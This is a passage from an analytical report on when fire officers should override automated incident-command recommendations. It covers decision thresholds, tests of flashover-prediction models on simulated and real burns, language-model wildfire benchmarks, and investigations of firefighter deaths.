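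Unfamiliar incidents are another reason to override. HMICFRS, the inspectorate for fire services in England, says in its glossary that "operational discretion" is for rare or exceptional circumstances, where a procedure would get in the way or no adequate procedure exists. The system's error rate at ordinary house fires may greatly understate its error rate at a fire in a garage full of batteries. But the officer may never have seen such a fire either, so *p*, the probability that the officer's alternative is better, doesn't rise merely because the system is less reliable there.

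Sensors can also fail. If both bedroom detectors have stopped working and the screen still shows their last readings, no current data from those rooms supports the order to stay, though it may still be right. The officer should then estimate *p* from his or her own observations alone.

Officers are responsible for their crews, and many would refuse to hand that duty to a program. This is a good reason to give officers the final say, but it doesn't make the system's recommendation more likely to be wrong. It affects the threshold through *F* if the officer gives extra weight to harm to the crew, which an occupant waiting for rescue could reasonably object to.

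Responsibility can also make officers override too rarely. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models people who face an extra personal penalty, such as an audit or public criticism, when they go against a recommendation and are wrong. If that penalty is *b*, the officer's threshold for overriding becomes (*R* + *b*)/(*R* + *b* + *F*). In the nearly empty house, a *b* of 20 units raises it from 10% to 25%. An officer who had noticed only the weak cue would then keep the crew in a hallway they should leave.

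McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers could let the algorithm withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low. A fire crew might take silence for reassurance, so the system would have to show clearly that it was making no recommendation.

### The case against overriding

People don't always override for good reasons. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites a pretrial risk-assessment tool used in Kentucky. Judges there were more likely to override a low-risk score for a Black defendant than for a white one. An officer could also misjudge *p*, or give too little weight to some people's rescue when estimating *R*.

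But software can be biased too. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people use a disease-screening tool with two models, one trained on data with too many dengue cases. Participants found it harder to judge when to rely on the model trained on that data. A command system trained mainly on fires that went badly might recommend leaving too often. An officer's bias is a reason to follow the system only if the officer's estimate of *p* is worse than one based on the system's record.

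Stress may distort that estimate further. In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) put 43 UK incident commanders through two simulated incidents. One was a contained fire in a high-rise flat, which the standard procedure covered. In the other, five children had fallen into a sinkhole, and national guidance allowed commanders to depart from procedure to save life.

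Twenty-three commanders departed from the procedure at the fire, but only 10 did at the sinkhole. Just five used their discretion as the guidance intended, all at the sinkhole. A blood test indicated that the sinkhole was more stressful. Butler and colleagues suggest that stress may have led commanders to rely on rules, though the two incidents differed in other ways. If they are right, stress could make commanders override too rarely when lives are at risk, as well as override badly.

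The officer's narrow view is another reason to defer to the system. A system with a drone picture of the back of the house may start with a lower *p* than one without it. But the picture can't rule out a fire behind a doorway the drone can't see. The officer can weigh the two views much better if the system's message includes a reason, such as "continue, fire below is out".

An override can also endanger people the officer can't see. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes four ways team members can depend on each other. In pooled work, each member contributes separately. In sequential work, one member must act before another can. In reciprocal work, two members go back and forth, and in intensive work, everyone acts together. Crews at two separate houses do pooled work. Opening a window after the hose team has water on the fire is sequential work, and an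 override there can expose the hose team.

The coordination objection therefore concerns *R*. In the nearly empty house, *R* was 10 units. If the crew's hose also protects the stairs that a second crew needs to get out, leaving could add 80 units to *R* and raise the threshold from 10% to 50%. The best reply is that the officer can reduce this harm by warning the other crews before moving, though a warning is little help if the radio channel is jammed. Obeying a wrong order may also endanger other crews, which would increase *F*.

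Hughes and Habli sorted 53 papers into five types of human-AI team and questioned whether findings from one type apply to another. The hotline staff's success is therefore weak evidence about crews whose tasks depend on each other. In the UK, NFCC has added a hazard and a control measure to its guidance for firefighters without a command role. NFCC acknowledges that these firefighters may face intense moral and time pressure, often with incomplete information.

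### Checking first and using rough numbers

The rule so far only lets the officer follow or override at once. The officer may also be able to check first, for instance by asking the commander a question or pointing a thermal imager at the doorway. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for this problem. Doctors withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat if it is above the higher one, and test only if it lies between them.

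Suppose a check would settle the question, but the delay would cause 3 units of harm. In the nearly empty house, the expected harm is 90*p* from following without a check and 10(1 − *p*) from overriding without one. The check is worthwhile only if both exceed 3, so *p* must lie between about 3% and 70%. If the delay would cause more than 9 units of harm, the check is not worthwhile at any value of *p*.

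NFCC advises commanders to consider using "Stop, think", a pause before acting or speaking. The pause makes sense while conditions are steady, but once the temperature starts to climb as steeply as it did in Kerber's burns, a pause could use up all the time the crew has.

The officer will rarely know *p*, *F* or *R* precisely. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports how 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh weighed the harms of treating and not treating. Their intuitive ratings on a ten-point scale implied a treatment threshold of 25%. The threshold fell to 5.9% using published data on the harms, 2.9% using the physicians' own estimates, and 2% after including their regret over an unjustified death. A 14% probability of tuberculosis would therefore justify treatment under every method except the intuitive ratings.

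Rough estimates can still be enough to decide. If *p* is between 40% and 70% and the threshold is between 5% and 25%, overriding is better for every combination of values. If the ranges overlap, the officer can't tell from the estimates which choice is better and needs a default that the department agreed on beforehand.

### Learning when to defer

Trust calibration researchers study whether people's trust in a system matches its reliability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. People are prone to both. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), they may discount an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms the human alternative, or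 they may miss errors they had the information to detect.

Von Felten and colleagues measured reliance by recording each decision before and after the advice, because a person who already agreed with the system may not have relied on it. They then calculated how often people kept a correct decision against wrong advice, and how often they gave up a wrong decision for correct advice. A fire department could do the same in a simulator. At a real fire, officers have no time to record a first decision, and nobody sees what the other choice would have led to.

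Research on learning to defer examines which decisions should go to people and which to models. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes a triage rule under which the machine either overrides people or leaves the decision to them, depending on whose decisions are better. To apply this rule, a department would need error rates for both officers and the system in each kind of situation.

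People may be unable to tell some situations apart, a problem that *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) examines. They can then judge the machine only by its average performance across those situations. Suppose a screen shows the same steady reading whether the detectors are working or have failed, and the two cases are equally common. If the system's recommendations are wrong 5% of the time with working detectors and 45% with failed ones, the average error rate is 25%. An officer who overrides only when the error rate exceeds 30% would always follow the system, even though overriding would be better whenever the detectors had failed. Marking failed detectors on the screen would solve this without changing the model.

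### A single override and a standing permission

An officer can judge a single override by the values of *p*, *F* and *R* at that moment. A department that gives officers standing permission to override has to consider every override that they will make under it, including the mistaken ones. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of wrong recommendations that officers override and *a* the share of right ones that they override. The permission does less harm than a rule of always following if

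*ehF* > (1 − *e*)*aR*.

Officers who override whenever they notice the strong cue reject 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. With *e* again at 10%, letting them do this is worthwhile if *F* is more than three-quarters of *R*. If they act on the weak cue instead, *F* must be more than six times *R*.

The commanders in the simulations departed from procedure in 53% of cases where the procedure fitted and 23% of cases where guidance allowed a departure. If officers overrode an automated system at those rates, *F* would have to be about 21 times *R* for overriding to do less harm than following. The comparison is rough because two simulated incidents are not a sample of a system's errors. A department could defend an officer's decision to leave a particular hallway and still refuse to give officers a general permission to override, especially if crews need to predict what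 the others will do.

UK national policy has become less permissive. NFCC's *Decision-making* (2025) announced the removal of all references to operational discretion from the incident command guidance but gave no reason. NFCC had supported the simulation study, but the notice does not mention it. Humberside Fire and Rescue Service's 2024 policy tells commanders to use operational discretion in line with the national guidance, which no longer provides for it.

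A department could also limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a series of decisions. The caseworker should use one only if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving it. With one override left and two decisions to go, that value is the average gain available at the last decision. If half of all decisions offer no gain and the rest offer 10 units on average, the overall average is 5, so the caseworker should use the override now only for a gain of at least 5. When a few cases offer very large gains, the caseworker does better to wait for them.

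Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers overrode a baseline rule most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Saving overrides makes sense when housing places are scarce. At a fire, a limit on overrides would raise the threshold for overriding for reasons unrelated to the building. An officer who had one override left and expected a worse fire later in the year would have a reason to keep the crew in the hallway even when *p* was well above *R*/(*R* + *F*).

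## Tests of fire-prediction models when sensor data are missing

The 10% error rate in the hallway example is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for an automated commander. Researchers have measured error rates for models that forecast flashover, which such a system would probably include. Most of this work comes from Andy Tam's group at NIST and its partners at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University.

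### How P-Flash copes with failed detectors

According to NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger*, most heat detectors are expected to work only up to about 150 °C, while flashover typically begins at about 600 °C. The detector in the burning room therefore tends to fail first, and the commander loses the most important reading before it can show the danger.

Wang, Tam and colleagues (2021), in *P-Flash*, built a model to predict flashover after temperature detectors fail, using 1,000 simulated fires on a single floor in which every detector failed at 150 °C. The model reconstructs the missing temperatures in the burning room from the trend before the room's detector failed and the readings from adjacent rooms, then uses them to predict flashover. It was right about 83% of the time on whether flashover had already happened and 81% on whether it was coming.

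Fu, Tam and colleagues, in *Predicting Flashover Occurrence Using Surrogate Temperature Data*, dropped the reconstruction. Their version of P-Flash ignores a detector once it passes 250 °C and uses the rest, giving more weight to the rooms that proved informative in training. For a kitchen fire, these are mainly the dining room and the living room. When the fire is in a bedroom at the other end of the house, the model gives very little weight to the kitchen and dining room readings.

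Fu and colleagues trained their model on simulated fires in a digital copy of a one-storey, three-bedroom house. NIST's CFAST program, which divides the air in each room into a hot upper layer and a cooler lower one, simulated 5,041 fires with different furniture, fire rooms and open doors. They used 4,033 of these fires to train the model, 504 to tune it and the remaining 504 to test it. The model correctly predicted whether flashover would occur within 60 seconds 86.5% of the time, and within 30 seconds 81.8% of the time.

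These percentages are based on short stretches of temperature data, which Fu and colleagues chose so that half came just before a flashover. At the 60-second setting, the model gave an alarm for 89% of those and a false alarm for 16% of the others. At a real fire, most moments don't come just before a flashover. If one in ten did, 1,000 moments would produce 89 correct alarms and 147 false ones, so only 38% of alarms would be right. The absence of an alarm would be much more reliable, because only 11 of the 764 moments without an alarm would come just before a flashover. According to NIST, most of the errors were false alarms, in which the model predicted flashover too early.

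### The 13 real burns

Steve Dongworth, the Calgary chief, had asked how anyone could have reliable data about events that nobody survives. NIST mainly uses simulations to get that data, and real burns can show whether the simulations are good enough. FSRI had burned a real house with the same floor plan 13 times to study fire damage patterns. Fu and colleagues ran the 30-second model on temperatures from those burns, none of which they had used in training.

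P-Flash did well on kitchen fires and fairly well on living-room fires, but it predicted none of the four bedroom flashovers 30 seconds ahead and only one 15 seconds ahead. It raised no false alarms in the bedroom burns, but neither would a model that never gave warnings. The lack of a warning was therefore almost no evidence that a burning bedroom was safe. An officer who relied on the error rate from the simulated fires would have greatly underestimated *p*, the probability that an order to stay was wrong.

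Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to the enclosure effect. In a small room, trapped heat makes a burning mattress give off flammable gas faster, so the fire grows faster. Their simulations used burning rates from standard furniture tests, many of which took place in open laboratories where the heat could escape. Temperatures in the real bedrooms rose nearly twice as fast as in the training data. The effect is weaker for wooden cabinets, which were the main fuel in the kitchen fires.

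An earlier check of the fire model CFAST against real fires showed typical errors of 10 to 30 °C. But those fires came from gas burners whose heat output the experimenters controlled, so the check could not have revealed that furniture burns faster in a hot room.

In two of the four bedroom fires, the front door and a bedroom window were open, and the model still gave no warning 30 seconds ahead. A closed room therefore can't fully explain the missing warnings, although NIST describes the bedroom fires as burning behind closed doors.

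In 2023, Tam, Fu and colleagues tested a successor, P-Flashv2, on the same 13 burns (*Real-Time Flashover Prediction Model for Multi-Compartment Building Structures*). They had simulated more than 110,000 fires, with more fast-growing ones, doors that opened partway through and windows that broke in the heat. Detectors now failed at 150 °C. The model was 87.7% accurate at 30 seconds and 89.5% at 60 seconds on simulated fires, compared with 82.7% and 85.6% on the real burns.

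The table compares the two models at the 30-second setting. "Other moments" are those when no flashover was due within 30 seconds.

| Fire began in | Flashovers recognised 30 s ahead, P-Flash | Flashovers recognised 30 s ahead, P-Flashv2 | Other moments judged correctly, P-Flash | Other moments judged correctly, P-Flashv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 60% | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
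| Bedroom | 0% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

P-Flashv2 recognised the bedroom flashovers but raised many more false alarms in the kitchen. (The paper's burn-by-burn counts give a kitchen figure of 7 out of 12, or 58%, instead of 44%.) P-Flash's perfect kitchen scores are also doubtful, because some of the warnings counted as correct may have been false. Fu and colleagues treated all 13 burns as flashovers, but the 2023 paper lists two of the four kitchen fires as never reaching flashover.

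In those two fires, the house was closed up and the kitchen cooled as the fire ran short of oxygen. The detectors had already stopped working at 150 °C, so the model received no data showing the cooling. Up to that temperature, the two fires looked much like the two that did flash over. At the 60-second setting, P-Flashv2 wrongly predicted flashover at 10 of the 16 moments that Tam and colleagues tested in the fires that did not flash over.

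Tam and colleagues blame gaps in the training data, which had fires only at floor level, while the cabinets burned higher up. Training the model only on the 25,853 simulated fires that reached flashover may also have contributed, because even its examples of safe moments came from fires that later flashed over.

A false alarm like this might be useful to a crew still outside. A closed kitchen full of hot gas can flash over once somebody opens the front door, and the alarm counted as false only because the house stayed shut. A crew already searching inside could respond to the same alarm by abandoning someone they had time to reach.

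The second round of tests was also easier than the first in one respect, because the model's designers knew where the previous version had failed, although the model had never received data from the 13 burns. All 13 took place in a single floor plan, so they provide little evidence of how the model would perform in other houses.

Even a correct warning leaves little time. A firefighter crawling under the heat needs about ten seconds to cover three metres, so 30 seconds is enough to cover about nine metres of the test house's almost 14-metre length, if the warning arrives instantly.

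### FlashNet and unfamiliar floor plans

P-Flashv2 requires a detector in every room and must be retrained for a layout with a different number of rooms, which a fire department can't do on the way to a call. *A Spatial Temporal Graph Neural Network Model for Predicting Flashover* (Tam, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents FlashNet, a model designed to work without being given the floor plan in advance.

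FlashNet represents the building as a graph, in which points are rooms and the lines joining them are relationships between rooms. The model combines each room's temperature history with those of related rooms. It uses the same learned calculation across the graph, so a larger house adds points but doesn't require a new model. Fu took the idea from software that estimates driving times across a network of roads.

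According to NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters*, researchers simulated more than 41,000 fires in 17 kinds of building that represent most of the US housing stock. They trained FlashNet on nearly 25,000 of the fires and tuned and tested it on about 16,000. When FlashNet had detector data only up to 150 °C, its best accuracy was about 92.1%, at 30 seconds. It outperformed five other models, including the group's own earlier one.

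NIST says FlashNet missed the fewest flashovers of the models compared, but gives no separate rates for misses and false alarms. An officer who stays in a hallway because there is no alarm needs a model that rarely misses flashovers, and an accuracy of 92.1% doesn't establish that. If half the test moments came just before a flashover, as in the P-Flash tests, that accuracy means the two error rates add up to about 16%. A model that missed 1% of flashovers and raised false alarms at 15% of other moments would have almost the same accuracy as one with those rates reversed.

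Fan, Fang and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *A Cost-Effective Data-driven Approach to Flashover Prediction across Diverse Residential Layouts* with gFlashNet, which uses the positions of the sensors as its graph. They adapt a trained model to a new layout with a small number of extra fires, and report high accuracy with much less data than training from scratch needs. Somebody still has to prepare the data for each new layout before a fire.

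When NIST announced FlashNet, Tam said the group would have to build and burn its own structures with real sensors inside before anyone could use the model at a fire. NIST's April 2025 project page, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Smart Firefighting*, still describes tests in controlled settings as part of the plan. A search found no published trial of FlashNet or gFlashNet on real burns, so the 13 FSRI burns are the only real-fire test found for this family of models.

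### Language models on wildfire tasks

A department might also consider a general-purpose language model, which could read radio transcripts and suggest tasks in plain words. In October 2026, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues published tests of 35 such models on wildfire tasks in *AI4Fire*, concentrating on six that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The models had to spot smoke, interpret aerial images, forecast fire danger and staffing, and answer questions about past fires. Each model answered the same questions twice, once without help and once with help such as an earlier picture from the same camera. The main comparison used 1,446 questions.

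The language models had to predict how many people would be working on a fire the next day. The simplest method, persistence, assumes that tomorrow's number will be the same as today's. Its average error was 14.6% of the fire's usual staffing. All six language models did worse, with errors between 15.7% and 24.8%, while a small statistical model trained for the task had an error of 14.4%. Showing the language models similar days from earlier fires made five of the six less accurate. Two of them mostly applied the median change from those examples to today's number, a rule that does much worse than persistence.

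Zhao and colleagues found similar results for fire danger when they scored how well each method ranked dangerous cases above safe ones, where 1 is a perfect score. A classifier trained on past cases scored 0.851, and the best language model scored 0.697. Only two of the six language models beat a rule based on temperature alone, which scored 0.654.

All six models also gave less reliable probabilities than a forecast based only on the month, partly because the instructions didn't tell them that fires made up 34% of the cases. The researchers then supplied that figure, though nobody could supply its equivalent at a building fire. With it, the four proprietary models were no longer clearly worse than the monthly forecast, but the two open-weight models still were.

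On questions about a database of 2.3 million past wildfires, the six language models scored at most 16% without access to the database and at least 88.5% with it. If this carries over to building fires, a language model would be more useful for checking the incident log to see which crews are upstairs than for judging whether the hallway will stay safe.

A fair test of tactical advice would compare the model with a simple rule, as the staffing comparison did with persistence. For a house fire, the obvious rule is the department's standing assignments for its engine and truck crews. The test would also have to vary the wording of the questions, because an officer on a bad radio channel will phrase the same question in different ways. When Zhao and colleagues rephrased the fire danger prompt, the ranking of the models changed.

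AI4Fire is only indirect evidence about such advice, because it includes no building-fire task and its scoring doesn't measure whether advice could endanger firefighters. Zhao and colleagues also gave the models no worked examples and set no options for extended reasoning, so the models might do better with a more careful setup.

### Sensors that give wrong readings

The AI4Fire researchers also found a fault in one of their data sources. In 67 aerial pictures of fires, the highest recorded temperature was exactly 187.424 °C because something had cut off all higher values. The dataset used a 200 °C threshold for fire, so it labelled these scenes as smouldering or free of fire. The error may have been harder to notice than a missing temperature because 187 °C is a plausible reading.

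P-Flash and its successors can handle detectors that stop reporting. Their tests don't cover a detector that reads 40 °C too low, one that keeps sending its last value, or a radio failure that cuts off the detectors in half the house at once. Even the real burns involved no failing heat detectors. FSRI measured temperatures just below the ceiling, and for the P-Flashv2 test Tam and colleagues discarded all readings above 150 °C to imitate detector failure.

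*Artificial Intelligence in the Fire Service* (Sampl, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a NIST publication, offers guidelines for AI in firefighters' electronic equipment, drawn up with help from firefighters and equipment manufacturers. According to GovWhitePapers' summary of the publication, the risks include poor data, deteriorating sensors and unpredictable behaviour in adaptive models, which keep changing after they enter service. A National Academies study of military AI adds that sensors can deteriorate gradually, for instance as dirt builds up on them. A detector that passed its test at installation may therefore be giving the model inaccurate readings several years later.

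A model can also become less predictable to its users as it improves. If a department replaced P-Flash with P-Flashv2, officers who had learned to be wary when the model gave no warning about a bedroom would now face false alarms from closed kitchens. Overall accuracy would rise, but the officers' experience of when to override the model would be out of date. A model that updated itself could cause the same problem without anyone announcing a new version.

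### What the officer would need on the screen

The display would first have to distinguish "no flashover expected" from "no forecast". In the opening example, the doorway where the officer feels heat has no detector. P-Flashv2 assumes a detector in every room, so it has no tested basis for a forecast there, even if the readings from the two bedrooms look steady. Besides marking failed detectors, the display should show which rooms the forecast covers and how old each reading is.

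It should also show whether the model has passed tests on this type of building, and whether the fire is behaving like those in the training data. Temperatures in the real bedroom burns rose about twice as fast as in the simulations. A program that compared the two rates could have flagged those fires as unfamiliar before anyone had thought of the enclosure effect.

But such a check would not have caught the false alarms in the kitchens. The temperatures in those fires were not unusual up to 150 °C, and the detectors failed before they could record the readings that would have corrected the forecast. The display could only have warned that the model no longer had a reading from the burning room.

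NIST also describes DeepLIFT, a method that identifies which sensor readings influenced a prediction and when. It could help a commander notice that a forecast for the back bedroom depends on the kitchen detector. It doesn't show whether the forecast is correct, and in 2023 Tam and colleagues still listed how the model uses its data as poorly understood.

The officer in the hallway can't study any of this. NIST says Tam's group envisions putting the model in hand-held devices that communicate with a building's detectors. Most of the detail, though, should go to someone at the command post, and the crew needs a short message such as "no forecast for the rear bedrooms, detectors lost". The officer would then know that the system had no evidence to contradict the heat felt at the doorway.

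### From a forecast to a task

The right order for a crew depends on its situation as well as the forecast, so a model's accuracy can't show whether a program would give each crew the right order. Suppose the model correctly predicts that the living room will flash over in 30 seconds. A crew in the hallway outside should probably leave, but searchers in the back bedroom may be safer if they close the door and stay with the person they have found.

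The crews' own actions can also make a forecast obsolete. Tam and colleagues varied eight features of the fires they simulated for P-Flashv2, including the wall material, the fire's size and the doors and windows, but they did not include water from a hose. Once the hose team starts spraying, temperatures may change in ways the model has no examples of, just when the commander has to decide whether the search can continue.

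NIST has since moved from forecasts to recommendations for people escaping a fire. *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* describes a model that identifies safe routes out of a single-storey building as the fire spreads. Occupants mainly need a safe exit, but a search crew may have good reason to go towards the danger.

No firefighter received a warning in any of these flashover tests, so the tests don't show whether a crew would leave in time or would still respond after several false alarms. Researchers could study this by giving search crews a mix of correct and false warnings in a training building and recording what they do.

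## Field studies of commanders and investigations of firefighter deaths

When an officer and a system disagree, the officer's error rate matters as much as the system's, and nobody has measured either rate. Most of what researchers know about officers' judgement comes from interviews with experienced commanders, who tend to recall fires they handled well, and from investigations of fires where a firefighter died.

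### How commanders chose what to do

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers from fire departments in the American Midwest. The US Army paid for the study to learn how people make decisions under time pressure. The officers averaged 23 years of experience, and all had at least 12.

Each officer picked an incident that had been difficult to command and recounted it from beginning to end. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and went through them again. At each decision, they asked what the officer had known, what else the officer had considered and how someone less experienced might have gone wrong. Each interview took about two hours.

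The accounts covered 32 incidents and contained 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. Klein and colleagues expected to hear officers weigh two options against each other, but this happened at only 18 of the points (just under 12%). At 127 of them (81%), the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. At the other 11, the officer had to invent an option. The officers made 78% of their choices in under a minute, not counting the time they spent working out what was going on.

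Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which took a week to contain. The local chiefs had long experience of house fires, but it did not help them recognise this one, which was unlike any they had seen. One of them recalled that "our heads were like stone." They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third day planning. The consultants they called in had fought such fires before and saw at once what was needed.

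Klein and colleagues studied how officers decided and did not score whether their decisions were right, so the 81% is not a success rate. It also depends on what the interviewers counted as a decision point. Officers often couldn't think of any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers sometimes suggested one that only a novice would consider and then counted the moment. Nobody measured how well two coders agreed. Klein and colleagues treated the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model.

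One of the 18 comparisons resembled an override. A higher-ranking officer had taken over command and given an order that the first commander thought was wrong, so the first commander had to consider whether to obey. Officers who usually act on recognition may therefore slow down when someone else's order conflicts with their own plan, though a single case can't establish this.

### The recognition-primed decision model

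Klein and colleagues explain how commanders decide with the recognition-primed decision model. The officer first takes in the smoke, the building, the likely causes and the goal at that moment, and matches the combination to a type of situation known from many earlier fires.

The match gives the officer expectations about what should happen next. It also brings to mind a queue of usual actions, with the most typical first. If there is no time to think, the officer carries out the first one. With a little more time, the officer imagines carrying it out and then goes ahead, changes it, or rejects it and moves to the next. The officer never compares two actions side by side.

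One of the rescues in the study followed this pattern. A semi-conscious woman was lying face down across the supports of a highway sign, and two firefighters were holding on to her. The commander first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens at the front, and he could see that turning her over would be dangerous. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind. He considered four options in less than a minute.

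The belt was too big for her. As the crew lowered her, she slipped out of it and fell, and firefighters on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that they could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists. He had quickly recognised a workable action but missed a better one.

Knowing what to expect lets an officer notice a mistake. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander aimed his hoses at where the smoke was coming from. If the water had been reaching the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was further inside.

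Klein and colleagues predicted that officers under time pressure would ignore software that offered them options, or would make worse decisions with it. They expected software to help if it improved the officer's understanding of the situation, but they tested neither prediction. If they were right, a message such as "fire in the basement" would be more useful than a recommended task, because it could change which situation the officer recognises. The highway rescue is a small piece of evidence against this, since a program that suggested the rope would have helped.

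An officer who decides this way will not compare *p* with *R*/(*R* + *F*) in a burning hallway, but a department could do that calculation in advance, choose the cues that should make a crew leave, and train officers until they recognise those cues without calculating.

### The crew above the basement fire

The study's best-known case concerns an officer identified in the 1988 report as Captain L, though later retellings usually make him a lieutenant. He led a crew into a house where smoke was visible but fire was not. The crew sprayed flames that kept shooting up in an adjoining room, but the heat did not drop. The captain had left the ear flaps of his mask open, so he could feel that the room was unusually hot, and he noticed that it was also unusually quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor collapsed over the main fire, which had been in the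 basement.

The captain attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues argued instead that he could tell the situation was abnormal, without knowing what was wrong, because the heat, noise and effect of water didn't match each other as they had in the fires he knew.

Sensors could in principle have recorded each of his cues, but a program would have needed more than the readings to detect that the cues didn't fit together.

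| What the captain noticed | What could have recorded it | What else a program would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual heat | A temperature sensor near the crew | The normal temperature for a fire of that apparent size |
| Unusual quiet | A microphone | Recordings of ordinary house fires, and a way to filter out radios and breathing |
| Water had no effect | A flow meter on the hose and a temperature sensor in the room | An estimate of how quickly the room should cool |

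The last comparison looks the most practical. Water cooled the fire rooms quickly in FSRI's test burns, so a program that detected no temperature drop after a crew applied water could warn them that their water was missing the fire.

A working heat detector in the basement could have reported the fire before the crew walked over it, which would have made this inference unnecessary. People usually tell the story in favour of intuition, but it is also a good argument for installing a detector.

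The 1988 report contains two versions of the ending. In the main text, the floor falls within a minute of the crew leaving. In the fuller account in an appendix, the captain is still inside. He had earlier sent Jack, the firefighter holding the nozzle, outside for a break, and the others didn't know. As they left, they called out that Jack was missing. The captain believed them and stayed to check, and he had to jump from a window when the floor of the adjoining room fell. An up-to-date list of who was in the building would have shown that Jack was already outside. The interview took place ten years after the fire, so some details of either version could be wrong.

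### Video from British incidents

Video depends less on memory than interviews do. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, used footage from helmet cameras worn by UK incident commanders. The researchers coded the footage independently and also played it back to the commanders to help them recall their thinking.

Cohen-Hatton and colleagues found that commanders most often went straight from assessing the situation to acting, with little sign that they considered the consequences first. This differed markedly from the models behind official guidance, which assumed that commanders form a plan before they act. It fits Klein's model, in which recognising a situation brings a course of action to mind. The commanders still explained their decisions after the event, but the footage recorded what they had seen and in what order.

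Acting without an explicit plan saves time, but it makes the officer's intentions harder for others to understand. If an officer leaves a hallway without saying why, neither the other crews nor an automated system can determine whether the fire has spread or the search is finished.

In *Goal-oriented training affects decision-making processes in virtual and simulated fire and rescue environments* (2015), Cohen-Hatton and Honey taught some commanders to ask themselves, before acting, what they wanted to achieve, what they expected to happen and whether the benefit justified the risk. These commanders were more likely to form explicit plans than those who received standard training. The experiments measured how commanders made decisions, so they can't show that the training would prevent injuries.

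The second of those questions would be especially useful when an officer disagrees with a system. An officer who says "if we're hitting the fire, it should cool within a minute" gives the whole crew a way to tell whether the officer or the system is right. If the room stays hot, the crew has a reason to leave that doesn't depend on anyone's intuition.

### Facts that never reached the commander

In several fatal fires, someone had the information the crew needed. One was a 2018 house fire on Woodscape Drive in Howard County, Maryland, in which firefighter Nathan Flynn died. According to the county, the emergency caller had reported smoke in the basement, and the homeowner told the first crew the same.

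At about 02:07, a firefighter on the floor above the basement saw signs of fire below him on a thermal camera. Nobody told the commander what the camera had shown. The crews went outside and entered the basement through its entrance, but could not find the fire. Shortly before 02:16, an officer reported heavy fire on the floor above, and the crews took a hose back up there. The Mayday came at 02:20, after Flynn had fallen through the floor into a crawlspace where the fire had probably been burning for nearly an hour.

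The investigators believe that the commander also had a basement fire in mind when he sent crews inside, but he never told them. The street had no hydrants, so arranging a water supply took up much of his attention. At 02:12 he announced that all three residents were out, but he did not change the strategy. The commander and the crews each had reason to suspect the basement, but they never combined their information.

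A system that received the caller's report and the thermal camera's picture would have had both clues 13 minutes before the Mayday. It would also have received the later report of flames on the floor above, and if it gave most weight to the latest report, it could have sent the crew up there too. Those flames were weak evidence about where the fire had started, because a basement fire that burns upwards also produces them. If a system had ordered the crew to stay off that floor, they should have obeyed, even though they could see flames there.

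The investigators also criticised routing every tactical decision through one person, because a commander can deal with only one decision at a time. They recommended that commanders give crews a mission and let their officers choose how to carry it out. Software could handle many decisions at once, which weakens this argument against central control, but it would still depend on crews' reports unless their cameras transmitted pictures automatically.

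At another Maryland fire, on 27 June 2023, the commander lacked information that the dispatch centre already had. NIOSH's *Career Acting Fire Officer Dies from Floor Collapse during Interior Fire Attack* (2024) reports that a neighbour told the centre at 04:05 that everyone was out of the house, and that another call came at 04:09 from a neighbour who believed the same. The centre entered this in its computer system, but the responding departments had limited means of reading updates, and nobody radioed it to the commander. When he arrived, he saw cars in the driveway and no residents outside.

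At 04:24 crews began attacking the fire from inside, and within about three minutes the floor gave way under a 25-year-old acting officer just inside the front door. A program linked to the dispatch computer would have received the neighbour's message 19 minutes before the crews went in. Nobody needed rescuing, so withdrawing would have meant losing only property. In the threshold rule, *R* would have been small, so even a weak sign of danger would have justified withdrawing.

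However, a neighbour's message may not account for everyone in the house. At one fire in Klein's study, the crews rescued two children, who died, but had no information about the parents and did not search for them. The crews later found the father dead in the garage. A system should therefore pass on "neighbour says everyone is out" in those words, with the time of the call, rather than changing it to "house empty".

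The crew at the front door in 2023 also had evidence much like Captain L's. One firefighter sprayed water until the heat forced a retreat. A second took over the nozzle, had little effect on the fire and also had to leave. The acting officer then took the nozzle and went in. Captain L had felt the heat and seen the water fail himself, but in 2023 that evidence was spread across three people. According to NIOSH, lack of experience and knowledge kept critical information about the changing conditions from reaching the commander.

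### Floors that gave no warning

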